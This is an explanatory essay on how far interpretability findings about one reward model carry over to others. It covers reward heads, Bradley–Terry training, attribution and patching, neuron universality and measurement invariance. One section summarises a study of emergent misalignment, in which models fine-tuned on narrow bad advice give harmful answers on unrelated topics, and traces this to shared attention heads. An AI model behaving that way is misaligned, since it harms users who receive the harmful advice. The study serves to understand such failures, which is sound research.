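# How far interpretability results about one reward model generalize to others

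## What a reward model is, and what interpretability results say about it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that estimates how much people would like the response. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. They collect many human comparisons between responses, train a reward model to reproduce them, and then use its scores instead of human judgments to train the chatbot, which is a separate language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward.

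Interpretability research studies the inner workings of neural networks, and a small part of it deals with reward models. Most of that work looks closely at one or two of them. Whether the findings hold for others matters because outsiders can't examine the most influential reward models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the ones inside leading laboratories are closed to any tool that needs a network's weights, the learned numbers that define it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reported that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model. That has changed a little, since the five models tested in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) include one from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. But what outsiders know about the reward models behind commercial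 chatbots is still mostly extrapolated from open ones.

The open reward models are also rather closely related. The ten that Christian and colleagues examined came from five developers but were built on only two families of language model, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) counts more than 500 public reward models trained on the same dataset, HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. Two open models may therefore agree because they share a language model family or training data.

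### How a reward model is made

Construction starts from an existing language model, the base model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it ends up with a long list of numbers, the hidden state. To predict the next token, a final layer turns the hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary. *InstructGPT*, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, had a reward model of the kind now standard: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes replacing that final layer with one that outputs a single value. The replacement is the reward head, and in its simplest form it computes

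r = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Nadaf analysed, h and w each hold 4,096 numbers. The network multiplies them pairwise, adds up the products and adds b. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as h moves along it.

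The training data consist of preference pairs, two responses to one prompt with a mark on the one that people preferred. Nobody tells the network what score a response should get. A statistical model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links scores to choices instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the link as follows. Suppose every response has a positive strength p, and the chance that response A beats response B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, divide through, and the chance becomes

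P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward model gives 2.0 to a response naming Canberra and 0.5 to one naming Sydney. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that people prefer the Canberra response is 82 percent. If people did prefer it, the loss is 0.20. If they preferred the Sydney response, the loss is 1.70, and training changes the weights much more to narrow the gap. Only the difference between the scores matters, so b cancels, and scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82 percent.

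Training usually changes the base model's own weights as well as w, but it is short. According to the *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook, the most common practice is a single pass through the preference data, because more passes lead to overfitting. Much of what an interpretability researcher finds inside a reward model may therefore have been there before preference training.

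### One head, many heads, or none

The design with one scalar head is the most common, and most of the evidence in later chapters comes from it. Some developers wanted scores that show why a response was rated as it was. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model built on a Llama 3 base whose final layer outputs 19 numbers instead of one. Each number is a rating on a labelled scale, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and the layer learned to produce these ratings from datasets of responses rated on the same scales. A second small network, the gate, uses the prompt to set a weight for each rating. The weights sum to one, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings. Safety should get a large weight for a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer, and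 a small weight for a maths problem.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation on a reference dataset. So even a labelled head may measure more than its label names. ArmoRM also has no single w, because the direction that matters changes with the prompt, and Nadaf had to use the average of the 19 directions for some analyses.

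A third form has no reward head at all. Take a language model before and after preference training, and compare how likely each version is to produce a given response y to a prompt x. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model it started from, and β a fixed positive number that sets the scale. A response that has become twice as likely earns 0.69β, and one that has become less likely earns a negative reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress how close the two constructions are: the data, the loss and the starting model can all be identical, with only the last step of the calculation different, and yet the resulting models generalize differently. The formula also works for models that share no training history. Christian, Thompson and colleagues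 (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied it to a Gemma and a Llama model, as if the one were a reward-trained version of the other.

There are also models that score each reasoning step, models that estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and ordinary chatbots prompted to act as judges. Interpretability work on reward models has so far focused much less on these.

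### The methods

Exhaustive token search examines a reward model's outputs without looking at its internals. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma-based models and 128,000 for Llama-based ones. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which words might be interesting. However, one-token answers are very different from the responses that reward models normally score.

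Analyzing full-length responses requires statistics. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed one reward model's scores on those labels. With other features held equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the same model, from before its developers added HH-RLHF to the training data, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower.

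Attribution divides a reward model's score into contributions from each part of the network, without changing the network. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the state at each token. Both add their output to a running total, and h is the final total. Since the score is w·h + b, a researcher can multiply w by each addend to get its contribution. A 32-layer model has 64 of these contributions, plus one for the initial input, and together with b they sum to the score.

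In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text, saves the activity of some component, runs the model on a second text with the saved activity pasted in, and measures how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a reward model, the output is the score, and a preference pair supplies the two texts. The direction of the swap matters because disrupting one component has no effect if another can do the same job alone, and restoring one has no effect if the job also needs another that is still disrupted. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out, for idealised cases, which interactions between components patching one site at a time cannot detect.

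Ablation is a cruder method that switches off a component by setting its activity to zero or to its average over a dataset, then measures how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression used to read information from hidden states, such as whether a response hedges. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful one could learn the task itself instead of revealing what the state encodes. Fein and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds, subtracting the average hidden state of plain answers from that of hedged answers to get a hedging direction. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it takes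 an intervention to establish whether the score depends on it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16,384 features on a reward model, and it used 64 of them for any one state. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Each feature is also a direction, so multiplying it by w shows whether it pushes the score up or down. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features.

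### Four kinds of claim

The methods answer different questions, and the answers don't travel equally well.

Some findings are about what a model rewards. Testing them requires only the model's input text and its scores, so anyone can run the same test on another reward model. Fein and colleagues tested five models, and all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was prefaced with an admission of uncertainty. The models differed on length. An older one built on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, favoured long-winded correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy right one. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Someone who had studied only the DeBERTa model could not have known that its result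 on hedging would generalize but its result on length would not.

Findings about where the reward is computed refer to locations in a particular network. Nadaf applied attribution to Skywork and ArmoRM on helpfulness, safety and correctness pairs, and the MLP of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. Both models have 32 layers, so "layer 31" (counting from zero) is the last layer in each. A network with 26 layers has no layer 31, so the claim has to be restated in terms of the last layer or relative depth. In that form it might well carry over, partly just because the last layer adds its output directly to the total that w is applied to. The two models already differ in the next most frequent contributor on safety pairs, which is the MLP of layer 30 in Skywork and that of layer 12 in ArmoRM.

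Other findings identify which features or directions carry a preference. Shi and colleagues ranked their autoencoder's features by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers in safety data, and feature 1472 came first. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, described it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The number 1472 is arbitrary and applies only to that training run. The description could hold for a second reward model, but only if somebody finds a feature there that behaves the same way. Directions raise the same problem, because two models may both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers without the hundredth number meaning the same thing in each.

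The last kind of claim is about what happens when someone changes the network. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, using six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, three mixtures of preference data and three random seeds. In the models trained only on harmlessness data, they found the 10% of neurons most active on that data and set their activity to zero. Accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by 12 points on average. The neurons differ between models because the search is run separately on each, but the procedure and its effect carry over. This kind of claim therefore holds up better across models than a list of neurons, at least within two families of fairly small models. They also tried replacing the neurons' activity with its average, but dropped that version because its results varied much more across models. How well the finding seems to generalize therefore depends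 partly on the method used to switch neurons off.

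## When two models can be said to share a mechanism

Interpretability researchers study particular networks, but most hope to learn about networks in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify generalizing from particular networks. Trott calls each network that a researcher studies a model instance, meaning one architecture trained from one set of initial parameters on one dataset. A reward model depends on more than these three things, because its base model is already a model instance, and its developers then choose preference data, a training method and a form of output.

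Psychologists have a similar problem when they test some people to learn about people in general, but they can at least name the population and ask how well their sample represents it. Trott argues that interpretability researchers usually can't do either. Developers build models for commercial or research purposes, so the existing ones aren't a random sample of all the models that could exist. The open reward models, for example, come from only a few base model families.

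Even with a good sample, we would still need to define what it means for a second model to have the same mechanism. An attention sublayer consists of several parallel attention heads, and a typical finding is a list of heads that do some job, such as head 1 of layer 3. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do that job in another model. The definition therefore has to rely on something other than matching head numbers.

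### Five kinds of correspondence

Neurophysiologists generalize about types of brain cell even though no two brains are wired the same way. They compare cells by properties such as what they do, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott builds on this approach and proposes five comparisons of this kind for neural networks.

At minimum, two models share a mechanism if components in both do the same job, wherever those components are. The harmlessness neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova switched off in two families of models meet this standard. A stricter standard also requires the components to be in the same place, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative to the network's depth (halfway through). Nadaf measured how deep in the network the score gap between two responses reaches half its final size. On helpfulness pairs, this happened on average 90% of the way through Skywork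 and 73% of the way through ArmoRM, so the two models correspond only loosely in position.

Correspondence in development means that a mechanism appears at a similar point in training. For example, two reward models might start to prefer refusals of dangerous requests after a similar number of preference pairs. Testing this would require checkpoints from partway through preference training. Relational correspondence means that components connect in a similar way. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, in which one head attends to the previous token and a later head uses the result to find what followed the current token last time, so that the model can predict it again. Two reward models might each have a head that detects refusals and feeds an MLP that raises the score, but in different layers.

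The last kind is configuration, a shared geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations. Nadaf extracted a direction for agreement in each reward model and compared it with the direction w of the reward head. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.34 in Skywork and 0.07 in ArmoRM. By this measure, the two models differ in how agreement relates to reward, although the averaging used to obtain ArmoRM's w may account for some of the difference.

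### When and where heads appear

Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on about the simplest mechanism available: attention heads that look one token back. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers repeated the training with different random initial weights and published copies from many points along the way. Trott used nine of these repeats, or seeds, at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 points in training. The text was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score was

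R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i−1), summed over i = 2, …, n,

where A(i, i−1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it.

In models of every size, the score of the strongest head jumped after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott correlated the curves over training for every pair of models. The mean correlation was 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models had slightly earlier and steeper jumps and reached higher peaks. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

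The main finding is that the curves jump at about the same time. The strong correlations add little to this, because any two curves that start low, jump once and level off will correlate strongly if their jumps are close together. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what the rest of the network uses the heads for.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examined how Pythia models work out the sense of an ambiguous word. Runs of the smallest model with different seeds also improved at this on nearly the same schedule, but the layer containing the key attention heads varied between runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs of one model and found the same large-scale structure in all of them, although one part of it went through a stage in two runs that it skipped in the other two. If reward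 models behave similarly, a claim about a particular layer needs evidence from more than one training run, even when the recipe stays the same.

### Objections

One objection is that interpretability studies individual models, so its results don't need to generalize. A company auditing its own reward model, for example, only needs the result to hold for that model. Trott accepts that generalization wouldn't matter if this were the field's only aim, but replies that most interpretability researchers are looking for general claims, and that the work would be far more tractable if such claims were true. Outsiders who want to know about the closed reward models behind commercial chatbots also have to generalize from other models.

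Another objection is that automated tools may soon find any new model's mechanisms quickly, so researchers could rerun the analysis instead of extrapolating. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how the results for thousands of models compare, and that knowing what makes two models alike is itself a mark of progress. On this view, automation would produce data for a theory of generalization but not replace the theory. This seems right, but anyone who has the weights would have less practical need to extrapolate.

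The tools for finding circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour, are also not yet good enough to settle comparisons by themselves. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two automated methods on five language models and six tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A difference between the published circuits of two reward models may therefore come from the tools used to find them.

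Trott also thinks that a match in function is probably the only strictly necessary correspondence between two circuits, but that a match in timing or connections as well gives more reason to believe they are alike.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as one of three speculative claims about how to interpret neural networks. They wrote that if its strongest form were true, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

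Testing whether two models share a mechanism is awkward because a network's neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two training runs from different random weights arrive at the same one, so neuron 500 in one model need not correspond to neuron 500 in the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to line up with another's.

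Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched neurons by behaviour rather than by number. At each of two sizes, they ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, then subtracted the best correlation with randomly mixed neurons. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model and about 4% in the small one. These neurons were usually easy to interpret, such as one that responds to medical text. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as they say, but they deliberately chose the most favourable conditions by using models with the same architecture and training data. A neuron in one reward model is even less likely to have a close counterpart in a reward model built on another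 base.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly looked for parts of a network that are more repeatable across training runs than single neurons. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied 26 designs of small GPT-style models and trained most of them 50 times. They matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, judging similarity by where the heads attend on 100 prompts. In an 8-layer model, average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 is generous, because several heads may share one best match. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which is worrying for reward models because they typically read far longer texts. However, weight decay, a standard training option that shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more repeatable with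 almost no loss in performance.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, was more stable than the individual attention heads. They measured the two differently, so it is hard to say how much more stable it was. The result is still mildly encouraging for reward models, because the reward head takes the residual stream as input, not the outputs of individual attention heads.

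Directions in that running total can't be compared directly across models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers a two-layer network and a small Pythia model, reports that models trained from two different seeds learn the same features, but that the feature directions match only after one model's space is rotated onto the other's. In a reward model, applying the same rotation R to the hidden state h and the reward head's w doesn't change the score, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. The angle between a feature and w is therefore comparable across models. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem of matching features, because the entries in two models' dictionaries don't come already matched either, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out.

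Researchers can also compare whole representations without matching parts. They run the same texts through both networks, measure how similar each pair of texts is within each network, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Bali and colleagues used for the running total, works this way. High scores on such measures supported the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores rise with the width of the networks and with the number of layers among which researchers pick the best match. After a correction for both, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though models still agreed on which texts are near neighbours. *What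 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast has more than one possible explanation, because the measures that still showed convergence differ from those that didn't in what they compare as well as in scale.

Relative depth is a cruder way to line up two networks, matching layer 13 of 26 to layer 16 of 32, for example. It has some support, since Bali and colleagues found that heads from networks with different numbers of layers cluster by relative depth. Nadaf used it to compare how the score gap builds up through Skywork and ArmoRM, and reports correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. But these come from a single preference pair per domain. Both models are also from the Llama 3 family and have 32 layers, so matching by relative depth only paired layers with the same number.

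The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) distinguishes a weak form of universality from a strong one. In the weak form, models arrive at the same algorithms and recurring patterns but may encode them differently. In the strong form, their internal representations converge too. Barez and colleagues consider the weak form better supported and the evidence for the strong form fragile. If they are right, a description of what part of a reward model does has a fair chance of applying to another reward model, but the coordinates of the internal representations have to be found again in each model.

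### Models that start from the same weights

Much of this difficulty goes away when two models are fine-tuned from the same base. Neuron 500 of layer 6, for example, starts out as the same neuron in both, and a short training run is unlikely to reorder the neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova relied on this when they counted the important neurons shared by reward models from one base, and when they copied activity from one of these models into another.

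A shared location is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani found that some components appear in the circuit for almost any task. With one of their two methods, switching off a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off a different task's circuit. So if the same heads matter in two reward models, they may be heads that matter for almost any task. A better test is to copy those heads' activity from one model into the other and see whether it has the same effect.

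Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran this test on language models. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, three times, once each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations about extreme sports. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

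They then looked for heads that push a model towards misalignment. They used 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned response. For each fine-tune, they averaged the hidden states over each response and took the average difference between misaligned and aligned responses as a direction. Next they ran the original model, replaced one head's output at a time with the fine-tune's, and measured how far the hidden state at layer 23 turned towards that direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers.

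Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 ranked in the top five in all three fine-tunes. With three random sets of five heads, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand. But it is easy to exceed chance here, because the three fine-tunes are closely related and the directions came from the same 50 pairs of responses, so the directions were probably similar to begin with.

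To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir had each fine-tune answer nine other prompts, 16 times each, while they replaced the output of its own top five heads with the original model's output. A language model judged the answers. For comparison, they repeated this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
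|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were as coherent as before. The effect is large for finance and sports but much less certain for medicine, where the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

The transplant itself used only the three shared heads. Let S be a model's preference for the misaligned response, measured as its average log-probability per token minus that of the aligned response. The recovery ratio is

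One way to test whether two models share a mechanism is to replace one model's heads with the other's (the donor's) and calculate (S with the donor's heads − S with the original model's heads) / (S with the model's own heads − S with the original model's heads). The result is 1 if the donor's heads give the same S as the model's own heads, and 0 if they give the same S as the original model's heads.

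A ratio of 1 means that another fine-tune's heads restore S as much as the model's own. In the financial fine-tune, S averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical fine-tune's. The medical heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or 58%. Haseeb and Tahir computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, which gives 0.59. The other five combinations had average ratios between 0.83 and 1.19, though single prompts varied a lot, from 0.11 to 2.32 for financial heads in the medical model.

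Some of the controls are reassuring. Putting a model's own activity back into it reproduced its original preferences. Replacing the medical fine-tune's top five heads in a model trained on harmless medical advice barely moved S, from −0.151 to −0.147. Scores on 30 maths questions changed by at most one answer. However, Haseeb and Tahir report no transplants from the harmless fine-tune and none at random locations. Without those controls, it is hard to tell how special the three heads are, because three fine-tunes of one model may resemble each other nearly everywhere. Haseeb and Tahir also trained each fine-tune only once, and they note that the result is not yet evidence about other architectures.

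The same experiment would suit reward models trained from one base on different preference data. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses would replace S. Because the ratio divides by the model's own effect, even a hundredfold difference in scale between reward models wouldn't matter. The swap isn't possible in this form between reward models with different bases, because head 4 of layer 21 in one has no given counterpart in the other, and its output would be in coordinates the other model doesn't use.

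## Whether the same measurement means the same thing in two reward models

Comparing scores avoids having to match heads and neurons, because any two reward models can score the same text. But a difference in scores may come from the models' scoring scales rather than from what they reward. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. If people in one country agree more strongly than people in another that immigrants should be welcome, their attitudes may differ, or the translation may make the statement easier to agree with.

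A questionnaire has measurement invariance if, among people with the same true level of the attitude it measures, the distribution of answers doesn't depend on the group. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives this standard definition, which Meredith published in 1993. Invariance makes the groups' scores comparable, but their averages may still differ, as *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) points out.

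### The levels of invariance

Factor analysis makes the definition testable. It treats the answers to several questions, or items, as signs of one quantity that nobody can observe directly. In each group,

x = ν + Λη + ε

where x is a person's answers and η is the person's true level. The loadings Λ are the number of points by which each answer rises when η rises by one. The intercepts ν are the expected answers when η is zero, and ε is whatever else affects the answers. Researchers fit this equation to all the groups together and require more and more of it to be the same.

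| Level | What is equal in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which quantity | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how fast the attitude changes with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Relationships and average levels |
| Strict | The variance of ε as well | The same as at the scalar level |

Comparing relationships across groups requires only equal loadings (Λ), because the intercept (ν) is a constant and doesn't affect how answers rise and fall together. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. A group's average answer is ν plus Λ times its average η, so a gap between two groups can come from a difference in ν, Λ or average η.

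Suppose three survey questions all have a loading of 1, and people in countries A and B have the same average attitude, which is 4. In A the intercepts are 0, so the average answer to each question is 4. In B a mild translation adds 0.5 to every intercept, so the average answers are 4.5, and people in B seem half a point friendlier to immigrants. No analysis of these answers can reveal the mistake, because intercepts of 0 and an average attitude of 4.5 would produce the same numbers. If the translation affected only the third question, B's averages would be 4, 4 and 4.5. No single average attitude could produce those numbers with A's intercepts, so the third question would stand out. Factor analysis can therefore detect a question that is out of line with the others, but not a shift that affects all of them alike.

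To test the levels, researchers fit the looser model, add the next set of constraints and check how much worse the fit becomes. They used to rely on a chi-square test, but in large samples it rejects models over trivial differences. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a common rule now is to accept a level if the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, drops by no more than about 0.01. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied these tests to survey answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal residual variances. By the 0.01 rule, the loadings pass but the intercepts fail, so a researcher could compare relationships between the simulated men and women but not their average scores.

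Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticizes the rule because researchers often accept the configural model without testing it properly, although every later step relies on it. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that psychologists who reported fit indices of this sort also tended to report higher levels of invariance.

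Full invariance is rare in survey data, and researchers often settle for partial invariance. They let the items that differ between groups have their own loadings or intercepts in each group, and use the rest to compare the groups. Some methodologists consider two invariant items enough. Simulation studies have disagreed about this, though Leitgöb and colleagues cite a detailed 2019 study that supports it. About a third of the tests that Putnick and Bornstein reviewed reported partial invariance. Another approach assumes that all loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, and uses Bayesian statistics to pull the differences towards zero. It works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but badly when the differences are large or systematic. Differences between reward models with different base models could easily be systematic.

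### Who takes the test

Applying this to reward models requires deciding what corresponds to a person, an item and a group. A survey has hundreds of people in each group, but a reward model corresponds to a single respondent. A reward model with a scalar head also gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information.

| Respondents | Items | Groups | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
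| Reward models | Preference pairs | Base model families | There are few models, and many are related |
| Responses | Several wordings of the prompt | Reward models | A similar structure may hide different preferences |
| Training runs | Preference pairs | Training recipes | Someone has to train many models per recipe |

Treating each reward model as a respondent best fits the questions people usually have, such as whether Gemma-based models reward different things from Llama-based ones. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats chatbots this way. But the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025 include only six based on Llama and four based on Gemma, two of which are versions of one Skywork model. That is too few respondents to estimate loadings for either group.

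Treating responses as respondents makes the sample large enough, since a researcher can score thousands of them with each reward model. If each response gets a score under five wordings of the same question, the researcher can use the factor model to test whether the wordings measure one thing within each reward model, but not whether they measure the same thing in both. One reward model might consistently reward accuracy and the other politeness, with similar loadings, so the researcher would also have to check whether the same responses score highest in both.

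Researchers who train their own reward models can control the training recipe, but they again have few models to compare. Tanwar and Atanasova's 54 models included only three for each combination of base model and preference data. With so few, it seems more realistic to use the theory as a list of things that can go wrong than to run the full sequence of tests.

### Why raw scores are not comparable

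In the Bradley–Terry loss, the constant b in the reward head cancels, and so does any separate constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtracting 3 from those for another leaves the loss unchanged. In Christian and colleagues' 2026 formula for the implicit reward, this freedom appears as a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. In factor analysis terms, each prompt has an unknown intercept in each model. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a response is neutral, and higher scores on medical prompts than on legal ones don't show that the medical responses are better.

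The units of reward can also differ between models. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the score difference between two responses is the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. If 90% of annotators prefer an unhedged statement to a hedged one, a perfectly fitted model separates the two by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If half of the annotators click at random, the share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. The annotators who paid attention have the same preferences in both cases, but the second model appears to penalize hedging much less.

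The outputs of a regression head such as ArmoRM's are in the units of its rating scales, and the unit of an implicit reward depends on β. The score scales of Skywork and ArmoRM, for example, differ roughly a hundredfold. Multiplying by a constant may not make the scores comparable, because rating scales have a maximum and log-odds don't. Two excellent responses can both be rated near the maximum even when people clearly prefer one of them.

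Even log-odds are hard to take literally for unusual inputs. Christian and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based reward model to score answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "pathologist" scored −9.25. Read as log-odds, the gap means people would prefer "LOVE" by about a million to one. No preference dataset could support such an estimate, so the gap probably reflects how the network extrapolates.

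Another problem with exhaustive token search is that the models don't share a vocabulary. Christian and colleagues (2026) had reward models score 263 words from a psychological word list, but when they compared the next-token probabilities of the underlying language models, they could use only the 82 nouns in both vocabularies. A larger comparison of Gemma and Llama covered 85,517 tokens, or about a third of Gemma's vocabulary. Even a shared token may not represent the same answer in both models. The Llama model gave some of its highest scores to "Har" and "Wis", presumably as the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Wisdom", but "Har" is just a fragment for a model whose vocabulary includes the whole word.

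### What the usual remedies leave

The simplest remedy is to subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. This removes the prompt's constant, just as covariances remove the intercepts in a survey. The gap is still in each model's own units, so a gap of 1 in one model can't be compared with a gap of 1 in another unless their loadings are equal. Counting how often a model scores the hedged response higher removes the units too, but then a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5.

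Ranks stay the same under any change to the scores that keeps their order, so they are a sensible choice for comparing many models, and Christian and colleagues used them in 2026. But a rank depends on what else is in the list. The thousandth token is in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary and the top 0.8% of Llama's, which is one reason to have every model score the same words. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. "LOVE" and "felicity" were next to each other in the Gemma-based model's ranking and only 0.09 points apart, while other neighbours may be much further apart. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that the scores distinguish more finely among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones, so a fall of ten places means something different at the top of the list than at the bottom. And if a model ranks words about fairness higher, it has to rank other words lower,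 even if their scores haven't changed.

A standardised effect is a score difference divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores. Standardising removes the units but makes the effect depend on everything else that changes the scores. Suppose two models each penalise hedging by 1 log-odds unit. On some set of test responses, the first model's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The second model also reacts strongly to unsafe content, so its scores have a standard deviation of 4. The standardised effects are 0.5 and 0.25, and the second model appears to penalise hedging half as much. Removing the unsafe responses from the test set could make this difference disappear. Researchers who standardise should at least use the same responses for every model and also report the raw pair differences.

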